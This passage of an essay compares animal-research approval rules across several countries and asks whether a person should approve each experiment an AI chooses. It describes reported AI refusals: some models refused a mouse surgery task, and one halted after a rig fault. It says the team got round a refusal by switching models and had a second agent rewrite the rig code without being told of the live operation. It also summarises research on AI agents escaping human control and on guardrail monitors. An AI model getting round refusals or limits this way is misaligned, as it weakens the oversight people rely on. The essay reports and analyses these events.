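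The 2013 guidance is much stricter about impartiality than US practice. Under the guidance, review solely by the applicant's own colleagues is "highly unlikely" to satisfy the Directive, so a US committee with one outside member might struggle to comply. Evaluators should also generally not work in isolation or only by email, a standard that US approval by one designated member would not meet.

Who evaluates a project still varies widely by country. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) counted 363 bodies that evaluate projects in the 27 member states and Norway, including 93 in Spain and one in Denmark. The Commission warned that having many authorities makes inconsistent decisions more likely.

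### Terms, amendments and a look back

A European authorization can last five years, two years longer than a US protocol. Member states may also let one authorization cover several "generic" projects by the same user, if regulators require the tests or if the user uses animals to make products or diagnose disease with established methods. A company that runs the same safety tests on one new chemical after another could qualify.

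Under the 2011 document, the person responsible for such work should be able to justify "each individual study" before using any animals, and to show that it uses as few animals and causes as little pain as possible. The same standard applies to "any scientific study". If an AI chose the studies, someone would have to understand its choices well enough to defend them. But the document is guidance and doesn't require that person to get anyone else's agreement, so it does not make each study wait for a person's approval.

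A change to a project needs a new favorable evaluation if it "may have a negative impact on animal welfare". Raising the maximum dose would normally require one, but lowering it would not. The Directive has no equivalent of US veterinary verification, although each country sets its own conditions for amendments. The epilepsy laboratory would probably need a separate authorization for its appetite study, because a project is defined by its scientific objective. The amendment rule alone might not require a new evaluation, since the study adds no harm.

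Some projects also get a retrospective assessment, in which the authorities ask whether the project met its objectives, how much harm it did and what others could learn from it. The Directive requires one for projects that use primates or include severe procedures. Evaluators decide whether other projects need one, and countries may exempt those with only mild or non-recovery procedures. According to the Commission's 2024 overview, users submitted about 30% of authorized projects for this assessment.

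This is the official check most likely to reveal that an AI spent years on permitted but useless experiments, because it covers results as well as compliance. But it can only detect the waste afterward, too late to spare the mice. The smell-learning project might never undergo this check if its procedures were moderate.

### Decisions about a particular animal

Some of the Directive's rules apply while a project is under way. Scientists must choose the procedures that use the fewest animals, cause the least pain and are most likely to give satisfactory results. An AI that always picked the most informative experiment, however painful, would break this rule.

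Reusing an animal can require a veterinarian's advice. The 2011 document explains what counts as reuse with the example of a scientist who tests a series of drugs in the same animal. If the scientist needs the animal's earlier results to interpret the later ones, the tests count as one continued use. If each test stands alone and an animal not used before would do as well, the later tests count as reuse, even though the animal experiences the same thing in both cases.

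Reuse is normally lawful only if the earlier procedures were mild or moderate, the animal has fully recovered, the next procedure is not severe, and the plan follows veterinary advice that takes into account the animal's whole life so far. A veterinarian would therefore have to give advice before an AI could return a recovered mouse to an unrelated experiment. A closed-loop experiment, in which software uses an animal's latest responses to choose what happens next, would rarely count as reuse, because each step depends on the same animal's earlier results.

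When a procedure ends, a veterinarian or another competent person must also make any decision to keep the animal alive. Software could recommend keeping a mouse for another experiment, but it couldn't make the decision.

### Article 23 and the people who design experiments

US training rules concentrate on the people who handle animals, while Article 23 of the Directive also covers those who design the work. Staff must have adequate education and training before they design or carry out procedures, design projects, care for animals or kill them. Those who design procedures or projects must also have studied a relevant scientific discipline and know about the species involved.

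Article 23 could be a serious obstacle for an AI that chooses experiments. On a strict reading, deciding which mice get which drug is part of designing a procedure, so a trained person has to do it. On the opposite reading, the article restricts only which staff may design procedures, and software isn't staff. That would be odd, because a laboratory could then let a program with no qualifications design an experiment, but not an untrained student.

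A more plausible reading, between these two, is that a trained person designs the project, including the drugs, the doses and the rule the AI uses to choose among them, and the AI carries out that design. This reading fits the smell-learning experiment, where the AI picks a listed drug and a permitted dose. It fits poorly if the AI invents a new kind of experiment, because the trained person would then have designed very little and mostly just given permission to use software.

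Even the strict reading wouldn't require outside approval, because the trained person could work in the same laboratory and adopt the AI's design. Staff who carry out procedures, care for animals or kill them must work under supervision until they have shown they are competent, but the Directive doesn't require this of designers. Authorities also may not know who the designers are. According to the 2013 guidance, some countries require the names of everyone on a project, but others accept a declaration that the staff are competent. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 23.

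### Britain's three licenses

In England, Scotland and Wales, procedures on living animals require three licenses from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government's guidance, *Research and testing using animals* (2026), lists an establishment license for the place, a project license for the program of work and a personal license for each person who carries out procedures. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* requires these licenses, and Parliament brought it into line with the Directive while the UK was still an EU member.

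A project license names a person who is responsible for the whole program and must be trained in designing such programs. The license lasts five years at most, and the Home Office must re-evaluate the program before varying the license in any way. This requirement is stricter on paper than the Directive's rule about harmful changes, but the holder needs no variation to run another experiment that the license already allows.

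British scientists use "protocol" to mean a section of a project license that describes the steps an animal may go through and limits how much it may suffer. The smell-learning project might have one protocol for breeding, with a mild limit, and another for the surgery, injections and smell tests, with a moderate limit. The laboratory could run many experiments under the second protocol. Like a humane endpoint, the severity limit is fixed and works only if somebody watches the mice.

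A personal license covers one person and specifies which procedures they may carry out and on which species, according to the University of Nottingham's *Personal Licences*. Applicants take a training course for each species, with an extra course for surgery. The license does not list experiments, so a technician can use it for years on whatever the project license allows.

### Could software apply a procedure under a human's license?

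Suppose a license holder places the tube in a mouse's brain, connects it to a pump and goes home, and at 3 a.m. the AI decides to inject a drug. The AI can't hold a personal license, because a holder must be at least 18, suitably educated and trained, and competent to handle laboratory animals.

Section 3 of the Act forbids anyone to "personally" apply a regulated procedure without a personal license. On a very literal reading, nobody personally gave the injection, so nobody needed a license for it. Parliament's original 1986 wording did not include "personally"; the word took effect in January 2013, which gives this reading some support.

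But the same sentence also requires a project license. If that requirement didn't apply when a machine gave the injection, a fully automated laboratory could inject mice without an approved project, and Parliament can hardly have intended that. The added word probably distinguishes the individual who does the work from the establishment, which has its own license.

A more sensible reading is that the technician who sets up the pump is using it to apply the procedure. The Home Office's *Conditions in personal licences* would then give the technician primary responsibility for the mouse's welfare, including proper monitoring. The technician would have to arrange overnight monitoring but wouldn't have to approve the AI's choice of drug, as long as the project license allowed it. A cautious laboratory would ask the Home Office first, since the Act's provisions on personal and project licenses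 don't mention software.

### Dutch checks on each experiment

In the Netherlands, the national authority (the CCD) licenses each project after an ethics committee has advised on it. According to Wageningen University & Research's *What is the license application procedure for an animal experiment?*, after the CCD grants the license, the institution's own animal welfare body assesses "whether specific experiments meet the conditions of the licence".

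Utrecht University's *Study dossier* describes such a check. The researcher writes a work protocol covering the statistics, number of animals, planned actions, pain relief and humane endpoints, and the animal welfare body reviews it. A researcher qualified under Article 9 of the Dutch law on animal experiments must set up the experiment, starting with the work protocol. The laboratory also keeps a list of procedures in strict time order, and a competent performer or supervisor dates and initials each step. This would make it difficult to leave a machine running with nobody responsible for it, although the initials don't authorize a step such as an injection.

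EU law doesn't require this review. Every institution must have an animal-welfare body, but the minimum tasks the Directive gives it are advising staff, reviewing how the institution monitors welfare and following the progress of projects. Neither university cites a national law that requires the check on each experiment, so the check may be the universities' own rule. Dutch law already required a qualified designer before it was rewritten in 2014. The old Article 9 barred an experiment unless a qualified person had determined how to do it, according to a CCD document on researchers' training.

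If the AI proposed a new experiment every day and a Dutch welfare body insisted on a work protocol for each, people would have to approve every experiment before it began, which would be slow. But a laboratory might submit a single work protocol describing the AI's whole range of choices and call it one experiment. The welfare body would have to decide whether to accept that.

Closer control has drawbacks. AEF's *Stelselevaluatie vergunningsproces voor proefdieronderzoek* (2022), an evaluation of the Dutch licensing system for the agriculture ministry, drew on interviews with officials and two group discussions with researchers. The researchers complained that detailed licenses left too little room to change course when results surprised them, and that waiting for an amendment could mean killing animals whose study couldn't continue. Some admitted to answering "tactically", for example by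 giving a high estimate of the number of animals so they wouldn't run out. Requiring more detail can therefore lead to a larger allowance of animals, the opposite of what a regulator would want if an AI were deciding how to use them.

### Canada, Australia and Switzerland

Canada has no federal law that licenses animal experiments. The Canadian Council on Animal Care, which sets national standards and certifies institutions, requires a local animal care committee to approve a written protocol before work begins. The committee reviews the protocol every year and can renew it up to three times, so a protocol can run for four years before the investigator must submit a new one. The yearly renewal is a good time to ask which experiments an AI has been choosing, but the committee renews the protocol as a whole and doesn't approve the next year's experiments one by one.

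In Australia, an institution's animal ethics committee approves projects under a national code of practice that state and territory laws give force to. A project can contain several activities that serve one scientific purpose. The committee reviews each project at least once a year, using a report from the investigator, and many committees limit approval to three years. A small executive group can approve minor amendments between meetings, but new projects must go to a meeting, so no single member can approve one, whereas in the United States a designated member can.

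In Switzerland, one license can cover a series of experiments with a common aim, although Swiss law comes closest in its wording to approving experiments one at a time. Under that law, a canton licenses an "animal experiment" after its expert committee has given an opinion. The license lasts up to three years, and the holder reports to the canton every year. A study director is responsible for planning the work and carrying it out properly. Vogt and colleagues found little about design in applications for these licenses, so even a license for an "experiment" can leave much of the design open.

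### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have not affected the European and British approval rules. The European Commission's *Report on the exercise of the power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) lists one amendment to the Directive's technical annexes since 2018. The amendment updates housing and killing methods for certain species, and member states must apply it from December 4, 2026. In June 2026 the Commission also published a plan to phase out animal testing for chemical safety, which McDermott Will & Schulte's *The end of animal testing?* (2026) describes as a policy statement, not binding law. In Britain, the official online text of the Act's section on project licenses shows no outstanding changes.

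### The systems side by side

| System | Unit approved | Longest term | Who decides | What triggers a new decision | Must a named person design or perform the procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protocol | 3 years | Institution's committee or a designated member | Significant change | A named investigator answers for the design; qualified staff perform procedures |
| European Union | Project | 5 years | National, regional or local authority | Change that may harm welfare | Trained people must do both, but some countries don't require their names |
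| United Kingdom | Program of work | 5 years | Home Office | Any variation of the license | A named, trained person holds the project license; personal license holders perform procedures |
| Netherlands | Project, with an in-house check of each experiment at some universities | 5 years | CCD, after an ethics committee's advice | Change that may harm welfare; the in-house body assesses changes first | At Utrecht, a named, qualified researcher sets up each experiment |
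| Canada | Protocol | 4 years, with yearly renewal | Institution's committee | Major change | A named investigator is responsible |
| Australia | Project | Often 3 years, with yearly review | Institution's committee | Change to the approved work | A named investigator is responsible |
| Switzerland | "Animal experiment", which may be a series | 3 years | Canton, after a committee's opinion | Change beyond the license | A named study director is responsible for planning and conduct |

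## What happened when software chose what was done to live animals?

Algorithms chose what laboratory animals saw and felt several years before anyone connected a language model to a needle. Committees approved that work in general terms, but nobody approved the algorithms' individual choices. The clearest exception is a mouse operation in October 2026, in which a veterinarian had to approve every irreversible step. The company that ran the operation seems to have imposed that requirement on itself.

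### Pictures designed for neurons

In 2019 three research groups published experiments in which software made the pictures that an animal saw. All three were closed-loop, although two of the loops ran over days instead of seconds.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in a part of the monkey brain that responds to objects and faces. Software showed the monkey a batch of pictures that a neural network had generated from strings of numbers. It kept the strings whose pictures made the recorded neuron fire most, then recombined and slightly altered them to make the next batch. After many rounds, the pictures often made the neuron fire more than natural photographs did.

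Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, built a model that predicted how neurons in another visual area of the monkey brain would respond to an image. They then used it to compute images that would push the activity of a chosen group of neurons beyond its natural range, or excite one group while keeping its neighbors quiet. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used a similar approach in mice. They computed the image that should excite each neuron most and showed it to the same neurons on a later day. Many of these images contained corners, checkerboards and other patterns more complicated than the simple striped patches that textbooks would lead one to expect.

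In all three studies, people chose the species, the brain area, the surgery, the goal and the search method, and the software chose only the pictures. The ethics statements name the committees at Harvard Medical School, MIT and Baylor College of Medicine and refer to the animal work as a whole, without discussing which images an algorithm might make. That seems reasonable, because the serious burdens on these animals were surgery and long sessions with the head held still, which a committee could judge in advance. Pictures that didn't exist yet couldn't be reviewed that way, but seeing one more picture on a screen does a monkey little harm.

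### Tuning an electric current

Electrical stimulation leaves less room for that argument, because a bad setting can hurt. Bonizzato and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous optimization of neuroprosthetic stimulation parameters that drive the motor cortex and spinal cord outputs in rats and monkeys*, let software search for the settings that produced the best movement. An implant with many electrodes has too many combinations to try them all, so the software used Bayesian optimization. After each pulse it updated two numbers for every setting *x*: the response it expected, μ(*x*), and how uncertain that estimate was, σ(*x*). A standard rule is then to try the setting with the highest value of

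μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

where κ is a number that people choose to say how much exploring they want.

Suppose one setting has an expected response of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has an expected response of 8 with an uncertainty of 4. If κ is 1, the scores are 11 and 12, so the software tries the second setting even though it predicts a weaker response. Such an algorithm will sometimes give an animal a treatment it predicts will be worse, because the result will be more informative. Here the consequence for the animal is a weak twitch. If the settings were drug doses, the same rule could do the animal much more harm unless people had first removed the dangerous doses from the search.

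The animal ethics committee at the Université de Montréal approved this work under Canadian national standards. The approval covered experiments in which software would try settings from a range without anyone having to agree to each pulse.

### Surgical robots that don't choose the experiment

In two projects from 2025, the roles were reversed, with a machine performing surgery and people deciding what it was for. *Computer vision–guided rapid and precise automated cranial microsurgeries in mice* describes a robot that scans a mouse's skull, estimates its shape and mills an opening where the scientist chooses. It made openings 2 to 4 millimeters across in under two minutes, with a success rate near 100%. Openings that exposed most of the upper surface of the brain took less than ten minutes.

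A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong gave an AI more varied work inside a live animal. According to the university's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), the robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels, and it stayed accurate when the lighting changed. In both projects, a committee would have known from the application what the machine was going to do.

### A mouse operation in October 2026

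Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco company that develops treatments for brain diseases, combined the two roles by letting one AI agent choose the treatment and then control the needle. Its co-founder and chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, announced the operation on X on October 28, 2026. In the post, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* (2026), he wrote that the operation had taken place the night before. The Dutch technology site WATTBA gives the fullest account in *AI-agent kiest gentherapie en voert herseninjectie uit bij levende muis* (2026), which draws on his posts and his later interview with WIRED.

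The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5. The team gave it a spreadsheet of 19 gene-therapy vectors, a mouse from a strain with inherited epilepsy, and a motorized surgical rig with cameras. The agent's only instruction was to reduce the mouse's seizures, especially the severe kind in which the body stiffens and jerks.

The agent chose a vector that strengthens the signal of GABA, the main chemical that brain cells use to quiet one another. It chose to target the lateral entorhinal cortex, where earlier research suggested these seizures begin. APPSO reports that the agent also considered the substantia nigra, a classic target in epilepsy research. The agent rejected that target because results there had varied between kinds of epilepsy, and one study had found no protection against the seizures the treatment was supposed to reduce.

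The agent took coordinates from three papers, checked that all three measured depth from the surface of the brain, as the rig did, and averaged the coordinates. The resulting target was 3.90 millimeters behind a landmark on the skull, 4.00 to the right and 4.30 down. Over five minutes, the agent then injected 250 nanoliters containing about 500 million copies of the virus. It set the needle's speed and the length of the pauses, and used the cameras to check for bleeding or leaking fluid 32 times during the operation.

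Ocana-Santero told WIRED that he wanted an AI to do this itself because models learn mostly from published papers, which usually leave out failed experiments and the small decisions scientists make along the way. He thinks that agents working directly with laboratory equipment will become more reliable.

### What the veterinarian had to approve

A veterinary surgeon opened the mouse's skull and closed the wound afterward because Exin, for safety reasons, did not yet allow the agent to do either. The surgeon also held a button that cut power to every motor and had to approve each irreversible step. *让AI自己做脑部手术，初创公司成功让智能体给小鼠治疗癫痫* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, likewise reports that the agent could not continue past such a step without approval. The rig limited the injection volume, and Exin barred the agent from getting around the limits or changing the rig's software.

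This operation therefore had a human approval step, a monitor and fixed limits. The veterinarian whose approval was required was standing next to the animal, which is unusual.

It is less clear what the veterinarian's approval meant. Putting a needle into a brain and releasing a virus there are both irreversible, so a veterinarian who disliked the agent's choice of vector could presumably have refused. But the published accounts describe a safety check during surgery, and don't mention anyone asking whether this vector was worth testing or whether a different target would have used the mouse better. A veterinarian could approve every step because the mouse was stable and the needle was in the right place, without forming an opinion about the experiment.

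No federal animal welfare rule requires a veterinarian to approve individual steps during an operation, so this was most likely Exin's own precaution. It was a good precaution, but Exin could choose not to take it with the next mouse.

### The position error

Partway through, the connection between the agent and the rig briefly failed. When the agent next tried to move the needle, the rig rejected the command. Its controller reported that the move would take one arm to 34 millimeters, but the arm's range is only 30 millimeters.

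The agent reported that the rig had probably lost its calibration and declined to try again. When the team reset the zero point and got the same figures, the agent declined a second time. According to APPSO, Ocana-Santero had seen what was wrong and wanted another attempt, with an anesthetized mouse on the table, and later described the experience as frustrating. The agent was right, because a fault in the motor software, together with parts that someone had earlier moved by hand, had left the controller with a false position.

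The accounts differ on who repaired the software. APPSO writes that the team had to change the code by hand. WATTBA, citing WIRED, reports that the team had a separate agent, running on Claude Opus 5, rewrite the code and did not tell that agent an operation was under way. The WIRED version is probably correct, since it is later and more specific, and "by hand" may mean only that the team stepped in. In both versions, the operating agent did not repair the software, which Exin had forbidden it to change.

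If WIRED is right, the ban was less effective than it appears. One AI could not alter the program that moved the needle, so people asked another AI to do it without telling it the fact that would have mattered most. It is unclear whether the veterinarian had to approve the repair. The operation took a little over an hour instead of the usual 45 minutes or so, and Ocana-Santero said the mouse recovered well.

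The rig's limit caught this error only because the error was large. A mouse's brain is only about a centimeter wide. If the controller had been wrong by 2 millimeters, the arm would have stayed within its range and the needle could have gone into a different part of the brain. A person or an agent watching the cameras might have noticed. A limit on fluid volume would not have helped, because the amount would have been correct.

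### The models that refused

Exin had first tried more powerful models. According to APPSO, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped as soon as it detected that the task involved biology. Claude Opus 5 simulated the whole operation but stopped before the live one.

Press reports give different reasons for the refusal. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* (2026), an Israeli news report, attributes it to fear of harming the animal. The model's own message, which APPSO assigns to Opus 5 and IT之家 to Opus 5.5, gives a narrower reason. According to the message, something had cut off the model's output when it began to write the surgical plan, and the same thing might happen during the operation, with the needle in the mouse's brain. Starting an operation it could not finish would be worse than not starting. This reasoning shows some concern for the mouse, but the model refused because of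 the interruption, not because it objected to animal experiments. The interruption sounds like the result of a safety filter, though none of these reports confirms it.

A model's refusal can prevent an experiment, at least briefly. But it isn't a human check, because no person has considered the case. Exin got past a refusal by switching to Sonnet 5.

### One list of vectors, three brain targets

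Two days after the first announcement, Ocana-Santero described a comparison of three models, each with its own mouse. EconoTimes' *Exin Compares Three AI-Guided Gene-Therapy Procedures in Mice* (2026) reports that all three received the same 19 vectors. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the entorhinal cortex, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the hippocampus, and xAI's Grok 4.7 the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The models also proposed different treatments and chose their own injection volumes.

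The choice of software therefore changed what happened to the mouse, even with the same list and the same goal. A laboratory whose protocol listed all three brain areas could have switched models without asking anyone, but one whose protocol listed only the entorhinal cortex would have needed an amendment before two of the three operations.

The comparison can't yet show which model chose best. Ocana-Santero called it "too early to say" and planned to check the mice's behavior and brain activity over the following weeks. Even with those results, one mouse per model would be a weak test, because seizures vary from mouse to mouse and a good result could come from a lucky injection rather than the model's choice.

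A committee might also ask what the mice were for. A protocol that described only finding a treatment for epilepsy would not obviously cover finding out which AI model plans surgery best. Exin could answer that comparing several proposed treatments is ordinary drug discovery, wherever the proposals come from. That answer works if the results for the three mice are about vectors and targets, but less well if they are mainly used to rank models.

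### Three nights of pictures and sounds

Exin's next experiment, reported in early December, gave the AI far more choices with much smaller consequences. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) describes a mouse in a virtual reality chamber with four screens and a sound system. Claude Opus 5 received electrical signals from the mouse's brain and muscles, readings from a motion sensor, and video from above. The aim was to build a "digital twin", a software model that predicts how this mouse will respond.

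For each trial, the agent simulated the mouse's response, showed the real mouse the pictures or played it the sounds, compared the two responses and updated the model. It did this 2,185 times on the third night. Ocana-Santero reported that the predictions improved each night, but that single responses and responses to new kinds of stimulus were still hard to predict.

The agent had more freedom here than the algorithms of 2019, whose designers had fixed the goal, the search method and the kind of data. Claude decided which stimuli to present, which data to collect and what kind of model to build, according to another Chinese account, 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026). Ocana-Santero set safety limits and otherwise left Claude alone.

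One of those limits ruled out rapid, intense flashing, which can set off seizures. The limit is sensible, but it covers only the hazard that someone thought of. Loud noise can also cause seizures in some strains of mice, so the sound system needed a limit too. The two Chinese reports mention neither a sound limit nor a cap on the number of trials. A committee using a form like UNTHSC's, on which applicants state such a cap, would have had to decide whether 2,185 presentations in a night were acceptable.

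It would have been impractical for a person to approve each trial at this speed. Antipov (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 взялся за клонирование живого мозга. Хватило 25 часов*, reported that the experiment lasted 25 hours. If the three nights were equally long, the third lasted about 8 hours and 20 minutes, which allows under 14 seconds per trial. A person could have approved a plan for the night or checked the results each morning, but IT之家 doesn't report either. It also mentions no veterinarian or stop button this time.

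IT之家 implies that this was the same mouse that had received gene therapy in October, but the other accounts mention only a live mouse, so this may be a mistake. If it was the same mouse, it was prone to seizures, and unless it already had electrodes, it would have needed another operation to implant them. That operation would need committee review if US rules cover the project. European rules might also treat the second experiment as reuse and require a veterinarian's advice.

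### AI plans and people perform

Mithril Medicine, a one-person biotechnology company that Anthropic recently bought, used AI more conventionally. WATTBA reports that Claude organized work with eleven laboratories, handling matters such as contracts and schedules, while people carried out the experiments. It doesn't say whether any of the experiments involved animals or how much say Claude had in choosing them.

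In practice, the arrangement adds people who have to agree, since each laboratory must accept the job and its staff must read the instructions before following them. If the job did involve animals and the laboratory was subject to federal rules, its committee would also have to approve the work beforehand, whoever wrote the order. A laboratory that runs the same test for many customers might already have a protocol that covers it, and then a new order could go straight to the technicians. They might well ask what the experiment was for, but a contract laboratory has less reason than a university group to turn down a dull experiment that a customer will pay for.

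Exin's approach may become easier to copy. The team built its own rig around Arduino, a cheap programmable circuit board, and wrote its own connection between the cameras and the motors. APPSO reports that Exin was waiting for an early version of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which is meant to connect AI models to instruments. A shared standard could well prevent faults like the one in October. It would also spare a laboratory much of the engineering now needed to test an AI's idea on an animal. The skull-opening robot of 2025 already automates one step that Exin left to a surgeon.

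The cases differ in who had to agree, and in where that requirement came from:

| Case | What the software chose | Who had to agree | What required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image studies, 2019 | Pictures | A committee, to the project; nobody, to each picture | Federal law for the monkeys; funding conditions or university policy for the mice |
| Nerve stimulation, 2023 | Stimulation settings | A committee, to the project; nobody, to each pulse | Canadian national standards |
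| Exin, October 2026 | Vector, target, volume and needle movements | A veterinarian, to each irreversible step | Apparently the company |
| Exin's other two models | The same | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exin, December 2026 | Pictures, sounds, data and type of model | Nobody, to each trial, as far as reported | The company set the safety limits |
| Mithril Medicine | Contracts and schedules; its part in choosing experiments is unclear | The outside laboratories, to each job | Contracts, plus animal rules if animals were involved |

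### Did a committee approve Exin's experiments?

No published account seems to say whether an animal care and use committee approved either of Exin's experiments, or where they took place. Y Combinator's *Exin Therapeutics*, a company profile on the startup investor's website, says that Exin opened and runs an animal laboratory in South San Francisco. That laboratory is the most likely location, but the profile doesn't connect it to the 2026 experiments. La Vie Zine's *Exin Links Claude Opus 5 to Live Mouse Brain* (2026) calls Exin a San Francisco startup but doesn't say where the mouse was. EconoTimes printed a picture captioned as a laboratory in Taguig, in the Philippines, but the picture is AI-generated and isn't evidence of where the experiments took place.

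The lack of any mention of a committee is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Scientific journals generally expect a statement about ethical approval, which is why the 2019 papers include one. Posts on X don't need such a statement, and technology reporters may not have thought to ask about approval. Exin may have had a protocol that listed every vector and target.

It may also not have needed one under federal rules, if it paid for the work itself and used purpose-bred mice.

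If Exin did need a committee's approval, the veterinarian's consent during the operation could not have replaced it. The protocol would have had to cover the October operation, most likely including the motorized rig, and the December experiment's electrodes, chamber, pictures and sounds. With that approval, Exin could lawfully have dropped its own requirement that the veterinarian approve each step, unless the protocol included that requirement.

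## Should a person have to approve each experiment an AI chooses?

For most protocols, a person should probably approve each experiment, as long as "experiment" means a set of animals given certain treatments and not each picture or pulse within it. Twenty approvals a year are a modest burden, but requiring one for every picture or pulse could mean thousands a night, which would stop the work without protecting anyone.

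### What the committee counted on

The main argument for a gate goes like this:

1. A committee that approves a class of experiments leaves someone else to choose among them.
2. It leaves the choice open because it trusts a qualified scientist to choose sensibly.
3. When an AI chooses, no qualified scientist does.
4. The approval therefore rested on something that has gone, and somebody should put it back.

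The opening step is sound for a protocol made of lists and ranges, and weaker for one that describes every experiment.

There is decent evidence that reviewers rely on trust. *Animal Research Regulation*, a paper about approval rates, notes that applicants describe their researchers' training and expertise, and the Swiss study by Vogt and colleagues found that officials approved projects on confidence when the design was missing. But the US training rules are narrower, covering the person who injects the animal but not the person who chose the drug. Even so, it seems that a committee can lose a safeguard it never asked for. For most of the history of these committees, nobody had to ask whether a scientist would choose the experiments, so committees may have relied on this without making it a requirement.

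An AI that chooses experiments removes the scientist only when its choice goes straight to a technician or a machine. Someone gave the AI its goal, and if the investigator reads each proposal and drops the bad ones, the scientist is still there. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay on AI and laboratory instruments, describes a case at Carnegie Mellon where no person was involved between one test and the next. An agent measured how a dye responded to dilution, judged the curve too poor to accept, threw the plate away, halved the top concentration and ran the test again. An expert would probably have done the same. A wrong guess with a dye wastes only a plastic plate, but in an animal laboratory, starting over could mean killing a group of mice and using another.

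Even if every step of this argument holds, it shows only that the committee can no longer assume a person will choose the experiments. The laboratory can fix this by telling the committee who or what will choose them. An AI that makes the investigator's decisions seems more like a new principal investigator, whom the committee would have to review, than a new postdoc, so the laboratory has good reason to disclose it. Whether a person must also approve each experiment depends on what that person would add.

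### Accountability and wasted animals

Having someone sign a short statement of why an experiment is worth doing makes that person answerable for the choice, because they can't later say they never saw it. The investigator already answers for the work, but in practice that means answering for broken protocols. Without a signed statement, if an AI uses forty mice in a pointless experiment within the approved limits, no rule has been broken and the investigator can truthfully say they never saw it.

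Requiring a person's approval might also save some animals. In AI Digest's *Research Robots*, AI agents spent 30 hours over two weeks running a study on human volunteers. They recruited 39 participants but left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare. Anyone who had glanced at the plan could have caught the mistake. If the subjects had been mice that needed brain surgery, 39 of them would have been operated on for nothing. Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote the survey, is an old model by now, and current ones are less likely to make such a basic mistake.

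Automation makes such mistakes more damaging. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots make and test new materials overnight at roughly 100 times a human researcher's speed, and each result informs the next experiment. The A-Lab team had to correct a 2023 paper reporting dozens of new materials after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. At the A-Lab's speed, an AI that misreads a result could run many experiments based on the error before anyone notices. People at the A-Lab still set the direction of the research.

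The two examples suggest that a quick check by a person can prevent some expensive errors, but they don't show that AI chooses experiments worse than scientists do on average.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, AI safety researchers Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division of labor for a different reason. They worry that AI agents pursuing goals in the world could escape human control. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own and take no actions.

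In research, this system would hold several competing theories, each with a probability, and propose experiments likely to reduce the uncertainty between them. The standard measure of that reduction is the information gain. For theories *T* and the outcome *Y* of an experiment *e*, it is

I(*T*; *Y* | *e*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *Y*, *e*)

where H is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose there are two equally likely theories of why a vector stops seizures, so that H(*T*) is 1 bit. An experiment certain to tell them apart gains the whole bit. One that would come out the same under both gains nothing. Testing a single mouse whose seizures would stop with a probability of 0.9 under one theory and 0.5 under the other gains about 0.15 bits.

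Pain doesn't appear in this formula, so an experiment that requires major surgery scores the same as a blood test that would reveal as much. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail, in which the Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate some plausible reading of the safety rules. The guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold, and it can refer doubtful cases to people.

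This only partly supports requiring human approval. In the paper, "Humans can then perform or simulate the sampled experiments", which puts people in charge of carrying out the work but doesn't require them to approve it. The AI does the first screening for dangerous or unethical experiments. A laboratory could follow the paper closely and still have a technician do whatever the system proposed. But the AI only gives advice, so nothing happens until a person acts on a proposal, and animal laboratories could easily require a signature at that point. LawZero, a research organization, is still developing the idea and has published a non-technical overview of it.

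Scientists already work this way with some less ambitious systems. According to *Eye on AI*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukemia. A panel of 30 experts assessed the suggestions, and three of the five drugs then tested worked against the cancer in the laboratory. Experts also selected the most feasible hypotheses from Robin, a system from the startup FutureHouse. Robin's developers estimated that it cut the time needed to reach an experiment-ready idea from more than 300 hours to under two. If a scientist then spent an hour reading the proposal, that would use up very little of the time saved.

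### The cost depends on the unit

La Vie Zine reports 2,185 trials for Exin's third night of pictures and sounds. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 18 hours to approve them, but the night's work probably lasted about eight. The epilepsy protocol has 60 experiments spread over three years, so a person would approve 20 a year.

| What a person approves | Decisions | Time for each | Total |
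|---|---|---|---|
| Each trial on Exin's third night | 2,185 | 30 seconds | 18 hours for one night |
| Each night's plan at Exin | 3 | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours for three nights |
| Each experiment in the epilepsy protocol | 60 | 30 minutes | 30 hours over three years |
| Each operation in the epilepsy protocol | 600 | 45 minutes | 450 hours over three years |
| Each stage of the epilepsy protocol's staged plan | 3 | 2 hours | 6 hours over three years |

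The times are guesses, except that 45 minutes is roughly how long Exin's operations usually take.

The supply of mice limits the number of experiments in the epilepsy protocol, so faster machines wouldn't increase it. If a robot operated on 20 mice a day, the AI would use all 600 mice in 30 working days. A scientist would then spend an hour a day reading two proposals.

That ceiling disappears if the AI can keep reusing the same mouse, as Exin's did. It also rises if the AI uses smaller groups. For example, 300 groups of two mice would need 150 hours of reading. A committee that wants a person to approve each experiment should therefore define in the protocol what counts as one experiment, perhaps any new combination of question, treatment and group of animals.

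### Objections

One objection is that the approved protocol already limits the harm. The committee has accepted the highest dose, the most delicate brain site and the total number of mice, so it shouldn't matter whether a person or an AI chooses the experiments within those limits.

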